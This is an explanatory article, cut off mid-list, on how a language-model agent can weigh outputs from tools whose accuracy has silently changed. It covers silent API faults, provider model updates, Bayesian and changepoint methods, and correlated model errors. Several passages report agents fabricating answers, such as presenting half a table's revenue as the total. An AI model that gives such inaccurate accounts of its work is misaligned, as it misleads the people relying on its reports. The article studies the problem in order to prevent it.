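# How language model agents should weight tool outputs whose reliability has silently changed

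## What does it mean for a tool's reliability to change silently?

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a database query or a calculator, and acting on what they return. Every tool makes some errors. If its data becomes outdated or its maker replaces the program behind it, a tool can start making more errors without the agent being told. How much weight the agent should then give the tool's outputs depends partly on probability theory and partly on how agents are built.

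A language model can only read and write text, so it never runs a tool itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and the required input format. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request called a tool call. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and writes either another call or a final answer. Terminology varies, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* counts everything around the model as part of the agent. The division between model and harness matters for trust because the harness can check or withhold an output before the model reads it.

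A tool typically returns text to the model, such as a number, a row of a table, or a paragraph from a web page. The model never receives the tool's code. If that code changes and the tool's description stays the same, only the tool's outputs can differ in the model's context (the text it reads before its next step).

### Loud errors and silent errors

Some tool failures are loud, meaning that the tool returns an error. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists codes that a web search may return, including ones for an exceeded rate limit and an internal error. The agent can then retry, switch tools or report that the data is unavailable.

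A silent error is an output that is well formed but wrong. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem with a broken calculator that returned 21, 205 or −25 when asked for (2 + 3) × 5. Ordinary web services produce subtler errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a catalogue whose documentation gives one filter a slightly wrong name. When an agent asks how many samples meet two conditions, the service ignores the filter it does not recognise and returns the number of samples that meet the other condition, with a status code that means success.

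Partial data is especially easy for an agent to accept. In a test by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an agent added up the revenue in a table and reported 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750 because the read had returned only half of the rows. They say agents accept such results so often because truncated data looks like ordinary data, whereas an error message such as "permission denied" can't be mistaken for a revenue figure.

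### Always poor, or newly worse

Reliability here means the probability that a tool's output is correct for a given kind of query. A tool's reliability can vary between kinds of query. For example, a catalogue that ignores one misnamed filter may still be accurate on every query that doesn't use that filter.

Many silent errors come from faults that a tool has always had. Dip and colleagues probed 15 public research services and found at least one silent fault in 11 of them. Ten ignored a plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Of the 14 services where they could test page size, six returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 failures in 15 scientific tools, most of them in the interfaces between the agent and the underlying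 database. They searched for likely faults, so the figure does not estimate how common such faults are, but it does show that information can be lost in many places.

These are standing faults, so their effects are already included in the tool's track record, meaning the history of its outputs that later information has shown to be correct or incorrect. After a silent change, however, the record describes the tool as it was before, and a long clean record misleads more than a short one. The boundary between standing faults and silent changes is not always sharp. A service that returns at most 1,000 records gives complete answers until the database grows past 1,000, so a limit that was always there starts causing errors only then.

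### The forms a silent change takes

The simplest case is stale data. If the job that refreshes a database stops, the tool may keep returning last week's values in the usual format. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of silent errors in e-commerce workflows, lists staleness among seven types of error but does not test it. An agent can recognise an old value only by comparing it with earlier or dated evidence, and the agents in the benchmark had no such evidence.

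A tool can also start returning incomplete results. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a service begins to pass on only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records". The meaning of a result can also change while its format stays the same. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes shifted units among the faults in its benchmark, as when a field that used to hold kilograms now holds pounds. Zhang and colleagues describe a profiling tool that labels a user who watches local football videos "local sports". After an update that gives too much weight to one term, the tool labels the same user "blockchain" because one of the videos mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens.

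When the tool is itself a language model, the provider may put a new model behind the same name. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes one such name and says that the underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated". OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records one of these updates on 24 June. Developers who read the changelog can learn of the change, but an agent that calls the model sees the same name as the day before. Such updates may be improvements, but they can also be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

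Finally, a working tool can read from a corrupted source. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which a logging bug wrote an error page into a cache. A language model later read the cache and produced an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered to its user as a routine digest. The original error was visible, but passing through the cache hid it.

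Current interfaces offer little protection against any of this. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting tools to language models. It lets a server flag a failed call, notify the harness when its list of tools changes, and publish a schema that its outputs must fit. None of these indicates a fall in accuracy, and a wrong output can still fit the schema, since "blockchain" fits it as well as "local sports" does.

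### Documented cases

In an early measurement, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. One task was to decide whether a number is prime, tested on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. By June, GPT-4 had largely stopped working through the problem in steps (its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four) and called almost every number composite.

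This result is often cited without a necessary correction. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the study's first version, pointed out that this version had tested only primes. The response tested 500 composites and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". It interpreted this as a change in the model's behaviour, not its capability. The 84.0% comes from a later version of the study that does include composites. The dispute about capability is hard to settle from these two tests because the later version drew from all composite numbers, while the response excluded those with a factor below 30, which are the easy cases. The dispute hardly matters for a program that relies on the answers. The program's accuracy depends on which numbers it submits, since the June model was almost always right on composites and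 almost always wrong on primes.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces a period of degraded answers from its Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. The first, on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed traffic raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Because the routing was "sticky", a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. Some callers could therefore have had nearly normal service while others received mostly degraded answers, even though the average was 16%.

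Anthropic deployed a fix for this bug on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared. Early complaints had looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the company's evaluations did not detect the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that calls such a model as a tool has far less information about it than the people who run it.

A tool built on a language model can become less reliable even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes a decline in the company's coding agent to three changes in the software around the model. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning, which Anthropic announced in the product. The second was a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. The third was an instruction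 to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. An agent that hands part of its work to another agent is exposed to all such changes.

In the system Wu describes, 22 incidents over eight weeks stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. This is one person's system, and the count excludes failures nobody has noticed yet.

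### What the agent can observe

An agent sees a tool's output but not its reliability. It can check the output against what the model already knows. For example, Sun and colleagues note that anyone can expect 120 × 131 to be around 10,000 and end in zero without working it out. This check is weakest when the model does not know the answer, which is usually why the agent called the tool. The agent may be able to call a second tool, but if both read the same stale database, their outputs will match even when they are wrong. Sometimes the agent also gets feedback, meaning later information that shows whether an earlier output was correct.

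Suppose a laptop cost about 1,200 dollars in a model's training data, and a price tool returns 899. The shop may have cut the price, or the training figure may be old. The tool may also have started to leave out tax or to return the price of a cheaper version. The output is the same in each case, so the agent cannot tell from it alone which explanation is right. Sun and colleagues therefore treat detecting an error and finding its source as separate problems, and add that the agent's own request may be at fault. Asking again seldom helps with a persistent fault. In tests by Dip and colleagues, a faulty service returned the same wrong count on every call. The agent needs other evidence, such as a second source, a series of outputs or feedback.

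### A stock lookup, and Bayes' rule

Suppose a shop's agent tells customers whether an item is in stock, and its only tool for this is a lookup that returns "yes" or "no". For months the lookup is right 95% of the time, both for items that are in stock and for items that are not. Then the job that copies warehouse counts into the lookup's database begins to fail, and the lookup's accuracy drops to 60%. It still returns "yes" or "no", nobody tells the agent about the change, and neither percentage appears in the agent's context. There is some feedback after a "yes", because the customer may place an order, which the warehouse then ships or cancels. After a "no", most customers leave, so a wrong "no" may never be discovered.

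How far should the next "yes" move the agent? Bayes' rule gives the general relation between evidence and belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the rule reads:

P(H given E) / P(not H given E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

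The odds after the evidence, on the left, equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a gardener thinks there is a 20% chance of frost tonight. Their frost alarm sounds on 90% of frosty nights and 30% of other nights, so the likelihood ratio when it sounds is 0.9/0.3 = 3. If it sounds tonight, the odds of frost rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%, so frost is still less likely than not.

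Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and each piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms, the gardener starts at −1.39 and the alarm adds 1.10, for a total of −0.29. If a neighbour's thermometer then gives a reading four times as probable on a frosty night as on a frost-free one, it adds 1.39. The new total is 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Adding both contributions is correct only if the two instruments err independently, given whether there is frost. An alarm that sounds equally often on frosty and frost-free nights has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds zero.

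On this scale, an output's weight is the amount it adds. For the stock lookup, that amount depends on the lookup's reliability, and the agent does not know whether that reliability has changed.

An agent can trust a lookup too much or too little. If the lookup has degraded and the agent trusts its answers as much as before, the shop promises goods it does not have. If the lookup is sound and the agent discounts it, perhaps after one of the errors that even a tool that is 95% reliable makes, the agent replaces good answers with guesses or turns customers away needlessly. Suspicion without good evidence can be nearly worthless. In an early design that Kaynar and colleagues tried, a second, stronger model reviewed an agent's final answers and vetoed those it judged fabricated; of 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Trusting a degraded lookup produces cancelled orders,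 which someone may notice, but an agent that has stopped using a sound lookup gets no more feedback about it and has little chance of discovering the mistake.

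## How much should a tool's output count when its reliability is uncertain?

The easiest case is a tool whose reliability the agent knows. Suppose a question has K possible answers, the tool returns the right one with probability r, and its errors fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong ones. If the returned answer is right, that output had probability r. If some other answer is right, the output had probability (1 − r)/(K − 1), because the tool had to make an error and also land on this particular wrong answer. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, so the output shifts the log-odds of the returned answer by

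log((K − 1)r / (1 − r))

The shift is zero when r = 1/K, the accuracy of a random guess. When r is lower, the shift is negative, and the returned answer becomes less probable than it was before the call. With two possible answers, the formula reduces to log(r/(1 − r)). With more answers, the same reliability produces a larger shift. A tool that is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 when there are two answers and 13.5 when there are ten, because a random error is less likely to produce any particular wrong answer when there are more of them.

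Suppose the agent gives an item a 20% chance of being in stock, which is odds of 0.25, and the stock lookup, which returns either "yes" or "no", returns "yes". If the lookup is 95% reliable, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, which raises the odds to 4.75 and the probability to about 83%. If it is 60% reliable, the ratio is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, which raises the odds only to 0.375 and the probability to about 27%. An agent that still assumes 95% after reliability has fallen to 60% will therefore be 83% confident about items of which only 27% are in stock, and nearly three in four of its promises to customers about those items will fail.

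The formula needs a correction when a tool makes one kind of error more often than another. Suppose the failing copy job leaves sold-out items on the list, so that the lookup returns "yes" for 95% of the items in stock and for 60% of those that are sold out. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and is only weak evidence that the item is in stock. A "no" has a ratio of 0.05/0.40, which divides the odds that the item is in stock by eight, so the agent should still take it seriously. The same problem arises when a tool can return many different answers. If a price tool's only error is to return last week's price, any other price it returns must be right. An agent that knows about such differences should weigh each output by its own likelihood ratio, because a single accuracy figure hides them.

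### A tool that may have degraded

The agent usually does not know r. Suppose that, whatever the item's state, the agent assigns a 20% probability that the lookup has degraded to 60% reliability and an 80% probability that it is still 95% reliable. There are then four possible situations. The last column is the probability of each situation multiplied by the probability of a "yes" in that situation.

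| Lookup | Item | Probability before the call | Probability of "yes" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | in stock | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.152 |
| sound | sold out | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| degraded | in stock | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.024 |
| degraded | sold out | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.064 |

The products add up to 0.272, the overall probability of a "yes". The two rows with the item in stock contribute 0.176 of this, so the probability that the item is in stock is 0.176/0.272, or about 65%. The two rows with a degraded lookup contribute 0.088, so the probability that the lookup has degraded rises from 20% to about 32%.

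A shortcut to the first result is to put the average reliability, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88, into the formula, which also gives 65%. Averaging the two final answers, 83% and 27%, in the same proportions gives 72%, which is too high because it ignores the evidence that the "yes" provides about the lookup's reliability.

The suspicion grows because a degraded lookup returns "yes" for 44% of items like this one, while a sound lookup does so for only 23%. A "no", which the agent expected, would have lowered the suspicion to 15%. If the agent had given the item a 50% chance, both kinds of lookup would have returned "yes" half the time, and the answer would have carried no information about the tool. So in this example, an agent without feedback can learn about the lookup only from questions on which it already leans toward one answer.

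Feedback is far more informative. If the customer orders and the warehouse ships the item, only the two in-stock rows remain, and the suspicion drops to 0.024/0.176, or 14%. If the warehouse cancels, it rises to 0.064/0.096, or 67%. Without feedback, a second surprising "yes", for another item with a 20% chance of being in stock, raises the suspicion to 48% and that item's chance to 56%. The agent should also lower the first item's chance from 65% to 56%, since the same doubtful lookup reported both in stock. These figures assume that the lookup stays in one state throughout. If it can change between calls, older evidence must count for less.

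### Philosophers' models of unreliable sources

Philosophers know this calculation as a problem about testimony: how far to believe a witness of unknown reliability. In their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bovens and Hartmann proposed a simple model in which a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser that confirms any claim with probability a, true or not. Write h for the probability of the claim and t for the probability that the source is reliable. After the source confirms the claim, the new values are:

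new h = h(t + (1 − t)a) / [h(t + (1 − t)a) + (1 − h)(1 − t)a]

new t = ht / [ht + (1 − t)a]

Let h be the prior probability that a claim is true, t the prior probability that a source is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable source confirms the claim at random. When the source confirms the claim, trust in the source rises if h is greater than a and falls if h is smaller. For example, suppose h = 0.3, t = 0.5, and an unreliable source answers by tossing a fair coin, so a = 0.5. One confirmation raises the claim's probability from 30% to 56% and lowers trust in the source from 50% to 38%. If a second and a third independent source also confirm the claim, its probability rises to 79% and then 92%, while trust in the first source recovers to 53% and then 61%, although that source has added nothing.

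People's trust in a source follows this dip and recovery. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) asked 100 participants about a stock market crash, which they thought unlikely, and then showed them three economists who each predicted one. Participants trusted the first economist less after the first prediction, and more after the other two economists also predicted a crash. When they then learned that all three had studied at the same school, which had a poor reputation, they lowered both their trust and their belief in a crash.

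The model assumes that a reliable source is never wrong, which is too strict for tools. If a source gives two conflicting reports on the same claim, the full model assigns probability 1 to its being a randomiser, even though a 95% reliable tool is sometimes wrong. Olsson's (2011) model avoids this by using a probability distribution over every reliability from 0 to 1, including those of sources that are usually wrong. The table above uses a simplified version with only two values, 0.95 and 0.60.

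*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to test whether updating trust in this way makes beliefs more accurate, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) extended the simulations to both models. A simulated agent received ten reports on one claim from one source. It started at 50% for the claim and about two-thirds for the source's reliability. A second agent kept its reliability estimate fixed at two-thirds. Across sources of every reliability, the agents that updated their trust ended up about as accurate as the one that didn't. The updating agents also failed to recognise a source that was usually wrong, because they could judge reliability only by consistency, and such a source can be perfectly consistent.

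Knowing how often such claims are true helped, but less than one might expect. The Olsson agent's estimate of the source's reliability was close to correct when claims of that kind were nearly always true or nearly always false. Its beliefs about the claim improved mainly when the source was usually wrong. When the source was reliable and the base rate was very high or very low, it did worse than the agent with fixed trust, because its expectations left the reports little influence. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem when there is no record of past success.

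These results apply only partly to an agent with a lookup. The simulated agents received ten reports on a single claim, whereas a shop's agent asks about many items and can compare the answers with what it knows about each. The simulated agents also used a convenient but faulty method. After each report, they stored one figure for the claim and one for the source, and treated the two as unrelated. The table shows that they are related, because after the "yes", the lookup is probably sound if the item is in stock and probably degraded if it is not.

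Suppose the agent asks about the same item again and gets another "yes". If the errors on the two calls are independent, the correct probability is 85%, but the stored figures give 90%. If the fault is persistent, as with the services that returned the same wrong count to Dip and colleagues on every call, the second "yes" leaves the probability at 65%. An agent that keeps the outputs as well as a running trust score can recompute the probability under either assumption.

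### Can an agent judge a tool by its own beliefs?

The joint calculation lowers the agent's trust in a tool when the two disagree. If the agent is the one that is wrong, it can come to distrust a sound tool and keep its mistaken belief. Suppose the warehouse has just restocked, so that 80% of items are available, but the agent still gives each item a 20% chance of being available. A sound lookup will return about eight "yes" answers in ten calls. By the calculation above, eight "yes" and two "no" answers raise the agent's suspicion of the lookup from 20% to 96%. After that, the agent gives an item only about a 28% chance of being available when the lookup returns "yes", though the true figure is 99%.

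Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, observed this kind of loop in simulated networks of 50 agents that all investigated the same true claim. Agents that exchanged reports and updated their trust approached the truth fastest at first, but when the sources were right only 66% of the time, agents with fixed trust overtook them. In some runs, the trust-updating agents split into camps with opposite beliefs because each camp treated the other's reports as evidence for its own view. An isolated agent with fixed trust learns slowly but avoids this loop, and it eventually reaches the truth as long as its source is right more often than not.

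Defenders of joint updating can reply that the agent's mistake was to hold its 20% figure fixed. An agent that allowed for restocking would have a second and, in this case, better explanation for the run of "yes" answers. A lookup that is right 60% of the time on both in-stock and out-of-stock items cannot return "yes" more than 60% of the time on average, so a long run at nearly 80% suggests that more items are in stock. However, a lookup stuck on "yes" would also produce such a run. Fixed trust doesn't fully prevent entrenched disagreement either. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* shows that two agents can move apart on the same evidence just because they started with different views of its sources, even if neither lets its opinion of the claim affect how it reads the evidence.

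The agent can avoid this loop by scoring the tool against outcomes. Hahn and colleagues distinguish this "outcome-based" updating from updating on expectations. In the simplest version, the agent counts correct and incorrect outputs, and it can add a few imaginary ones to represent its prior belief. With two imaginary successes and one imaginary failure, the starting estimate is 2/3, and eight correct outputs in ten raise it to 10/13, or 77%. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that this method treats the outcomes as certain, though they seldom are completely. In the shop example, a worker finding an empty shelf is still far better evidence than the agent's own expectation, but the agent gets that evidence only after a "yes" answer and an order.

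### Estimating reliability without an answer key

When outcomes are missing, the agent can still count how often the tool agrees with it. Suppose the agent is right with probability a and the tool with probability b, their errors are independent, and there are two possible answers. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) uses this relation to explain how people might judge advisers without feedback. An agent that is right 70% of the time would agree with the sound lookup on 68% of calls and with the degraded one on 54%. Chance typically moves such a rate by about seven points over 50 calls, so the agent would need a fairly long run to be sure of the difference. An agent that only guesses agrees with every tool half the time, so it can't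 use agreement to judge their reliability.

The raw agreement rate underestimates the tool's accuracy, since even a perfect tool would agree with this agent only 70% of the time. Weighting by the agent's confidence improves the estimate. If the agent is 80% sure of its answer, it counts the tool as 80% likely to be right on that call when the tool agrees and 20% likely when it disagrees. Calls on which the agent is nearly certain then provide the most information about the tool, and the agent can discover that a tool is more accurate than the agent itself. This works only if the agent's confidence tracks its accuracy and the tool is about as reliable on questions the agent finds easy as on the hard ones, where the agent needs help.

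In three experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung, participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the one with more dots, and rated their confidence. They then heard a virtual adviser and could revise their answer. Half of them got feedback. In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers were right 80% or 60% of the time and erred independently of the participant. People gave more weight to the accurate advisers, with no reliable difference between those who got feedback and those who didn't.

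The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant on only 60% of trials, while another was right 60% of the time and agreed on 80%. The second adviser agreed with participants slightly more often when the participants were wrong than when they were right. Without feedback, participants' ratings of the advisers depended on agreement and showed no effect of accuracy, although accuracy still had a small effect on how far the advice moved their answers. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings more than agreement did.

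In the third experiment, three advisers had the same accuracy and the same overall agreement rate, but one tended to agree when the participant was right and already confident, so it had the least to add. Participants who received no feedback trusted this adviser most, though its lead over one of the other two was not statistically reliable. Weighting by confidence had favoured the adviser that repeated what they already believed. Participants who received feedback trusted it least.

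An agent with several tools can estimate their reliability by comparing their answers instead of relying on its own opinion. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers patient records in which different observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Its method estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together. It can begin by taking the majority answer for each case as correct and estimating how often each observer errs in each direction. It then recomputes the probability of every answer, giving more weight to observers who seem accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

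A small example shows why this can work. The agreement formula can be rewritten as 2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Suppose the lookup agrees with a supplier's feed on 58% of items and with a second catalogue on 56%, while the feed and the catalogue agree with each other on 74%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.12 and 0.48. If r is the lookup's reliability, then (2r − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.12/0.48 = 0.04, so 2r − 1 is 0.2 and r is 60%. The same steps give 90% for the feed and 80% for the catalogue. The agent has identified the degraded tool without checking any shelves. This calculation is impossible with only two tools, because there is one agreement rate and two unknowns.

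Even with three tools, the square root leaves an ambiguity, because the tools would agree at the same rates if they were right 40%, 10% and 20% of the time. The data alone can't show which set of accuracies is correct, so an outside assumption is needed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models that grade other models' work, assumes that the majority is usually right.

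### Shared errors

Both methods assume that the sources err independently given the true answer. Suppose the lookup and the second catalogue read the same stale database. They always agree, each is right 60% of the time, and each agrees with the 90% reliable feed on 58% of items. The three-tool calculation then estimates reliability at 100% for the lookup and the catalogue and 58% for the feed, so an agent using these estimates would fully trust the two stale tools and nearly disregard the only good one.

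Agreement with the agent's own opinion fails in the same way. An agent that is right 70% of the time agrees with a sound, independent lookup on 68% of calls. It agrees on 90% of calls with a lookup that is right only 60% of the time, if that lookup is wrong on every question the agent gets wrong. Stale data makes this a practical problem, because a model's training data is also a snapshot of the past. A tool that has stopped updating may match what the model learned in training, while a tool with current data contradicts it.

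How large the overlap is depends on how strongly the errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same false claims and accept them with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models err on 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. If the better model errs only on claims the other also gets wrong, both will be wrong on 5%, even though neither model's accuracy has changed.

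Language models share errors, which matters when a tool is itself a model or an agent asks a second model to check an output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of benchmark results and 42% on another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so greater accuracy alone does not remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

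A better voting rule recovers little of the loss from correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula says that k judges with error correlation ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.2, and adding more with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even when Kohli gave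 them the correct answers to learn from.

Confidence does not reliably expose shared errors either. In an exploratory test on 46 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two providers sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, and that all four models tested missed six of the questions. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from a different model family helped only slightly at best. They compared pairs among 15 models, using classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. A checker's accuracy matters at least as much as its model family.

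An agent with several tools cannot simply add up their weights, because the tools may share errors. Suppose two lookups, each 95% reliable, both return "yes" for an item that had a 20% chance of being a "yes". If their errors are independent, the probability rises to 99%. If both read the same database, the second "yes" only repeats the first, and the probability stays at the 83% that one lookup justifies. The outputs look identical in both cases, so the agent needs to know where each tool gets its data.

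Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum, because it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which look the same as cases where both are right. A stale database produces errors that this count misses. If it still lists a sold-out item as in stock, two lookups that read it will both return "yes" when asked whether the item is in stock and "no" when asked whether it is sold out.

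## How should the weight change when the tool may have changed?

Suppose the agent keeps a track record of the stock lookup, and 190 of its 200 checked calls were correct. A checked call is one for which feedback later shows whether the output was right. (The counts below assume that checks fall on "yes" and "no" answers alike, although customers' orders check only the "yes" answers, which are less accurate when few items are in stock.) The record puts the lookup's reliability at 95%. Then the copy job starts to fail, and the lookup is right only 60% of the time. After n more checked calls, the share of correct outputs in the whole record is on average

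(190 + 0.6n) / (200 + n)

This share falls to 80% only at n = 150. A longer record makes the delay longer. After 1,000 checked calls with 50 errors, the share takes 750 more calls to fall to 80%.

The count adjusts slowly because it assumes that the tool's reliability never changes. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) make this point about the beta model, a common way of turning such counts into trust. The model gives each party a fixed probability of success, so it treats an output from last year as just as informative as one from this morning.

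### Forgetting old outputs

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a remedy for online marketplaces, where a seller with a good name may start to behave badly. For a tool, their method keeps two running totals, c for correct outputs and w for wrong ones. At each check it multiplies both totals by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, then adds 1 to the total that the new output belongs to:

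new c = λc + 1 if the output was correct, otherwise λc

new w = λw + 1 if the output was wrong, otherwise λw

The estimated reliability is (c + 1)/(c + w + 2), which includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With λ = 1 all outputs count equally, and with λ = 0 only the latest output counts.

With λ = 0.95, an output counts half as much after about 14 further checks, and all past outputs together never count for more than 20 new ones. If the lookup's accuracy drops from 95% to 60%, the discounted share of correct outputs, c/(c + w), falls to 80% after about 11 checked calls, whether the record before the drop was 200 calls long or 2,000.

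Discounting makes the estimate noisier while the tool's reliability stays the same. The discounted share typically strays about 3.5 percentage points from the true 95%, compared with 1.5 points for a plain average over 200 calls, and the plain average keeps improving with more calls. Discounting also limits how high the estimate can go. The real outputs never have a combined weight of more than 20, so the two imaginary ones keep some influence, and a tool that makes no errors gets an estimate of at most 21/22, or about 95%. Jøsang and Ismail varied the discount factor and observed that faster forgetting makes the rating settle sooner and at a less extreme value. In their example of 25 good transactions followed by 25 bad ones, a system that forgets nothing ends at 50%. By their formula, a factor of 0.9 gives 14%.

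### A filter for two states

A forgetting factor treats every error alike, whatever the agent knows about how the tool fails. Suppose the agent knows that the lookup is either sound (95%) or degraded (60%), and that at each call there is a 1 in 100 chance that a sound lookup has just degraded. This chance is the hazard rate. Let p be the probability, after the last check, that the lookup is degraded. Each new checked call then takes two steps. The first allows for a change since the last call:

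p′ = p + (1 − p) × 0.01

The second applies Bayes' rule to the odds p′/(1 − p′). A degraded lookup errs on 40% of calls and a sound one on 5%, so an error multiplies the odds by 8. A correct output multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63.

After a long run of correct outputs, the two steps balance, and p′ is about 3% before each call. It never reaches zero, because the lookup could always have just changed. One error raises the probability of degradation to 18%, a second in a row to 65%, and a third to 94%. If correct outputs follow the first error instead, it takes six of them to bring the probability back to 3%.

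As before, the average reliability determines the weight of the next output. For an item with a 20% chance of being in stock, a "yes" raises that chance to 80% when the record is clean, to 65% after one error and to only 39% after two. With λ = 0.95, two errors in a row lower the discounted count's share of correct outputs only from 95% to 86%, whereas they lower the filter's average reliability to 72%. The stronger reaction is justified because the filter has a model of how the tool degrades. A working lookup also produces two errors in a row, but only about once in 420 checked calls, and at this hazard rate a real change comes much sooner.

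Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, review the theory behind this filter, which the mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed. If the agent must declare when the tool has changed, doing so when p crosses a fixed threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. This result assumes that the agent knows the hazard rate and both error rates, that checked outputs are independent apart from the change, and that a degraded tool stays degraded. If the agent expects repairs, it can include a small probability of returning to the sound state in the first step.

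### When the new reliability is unknown

An agent rarely knows in advance that a failing lookup will be right exactly 60% of the time. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave a method that doesn't need this figure. Instead of asking whether the tool is sound or degraded, it asks how many outputs have arrived since the last change, a number they call the run length. The agent keeps a list of possible run lengths, each with a probability and its own count of correct and wrong outputs since that change. For every newly checked output it does the following:

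1. For each run length, it calculates how probable the new result was, using only the outputs within that run.
2. It multiplies the run length's probability by this figure and by 1 minus the hazard rate, and lengthens the run by one.
3. It collects the remaining share, the part multiplied by the hazard rate, from all the run lengths and assigns it to a new run of length zero.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and adds the result to the count of every run that contains it.
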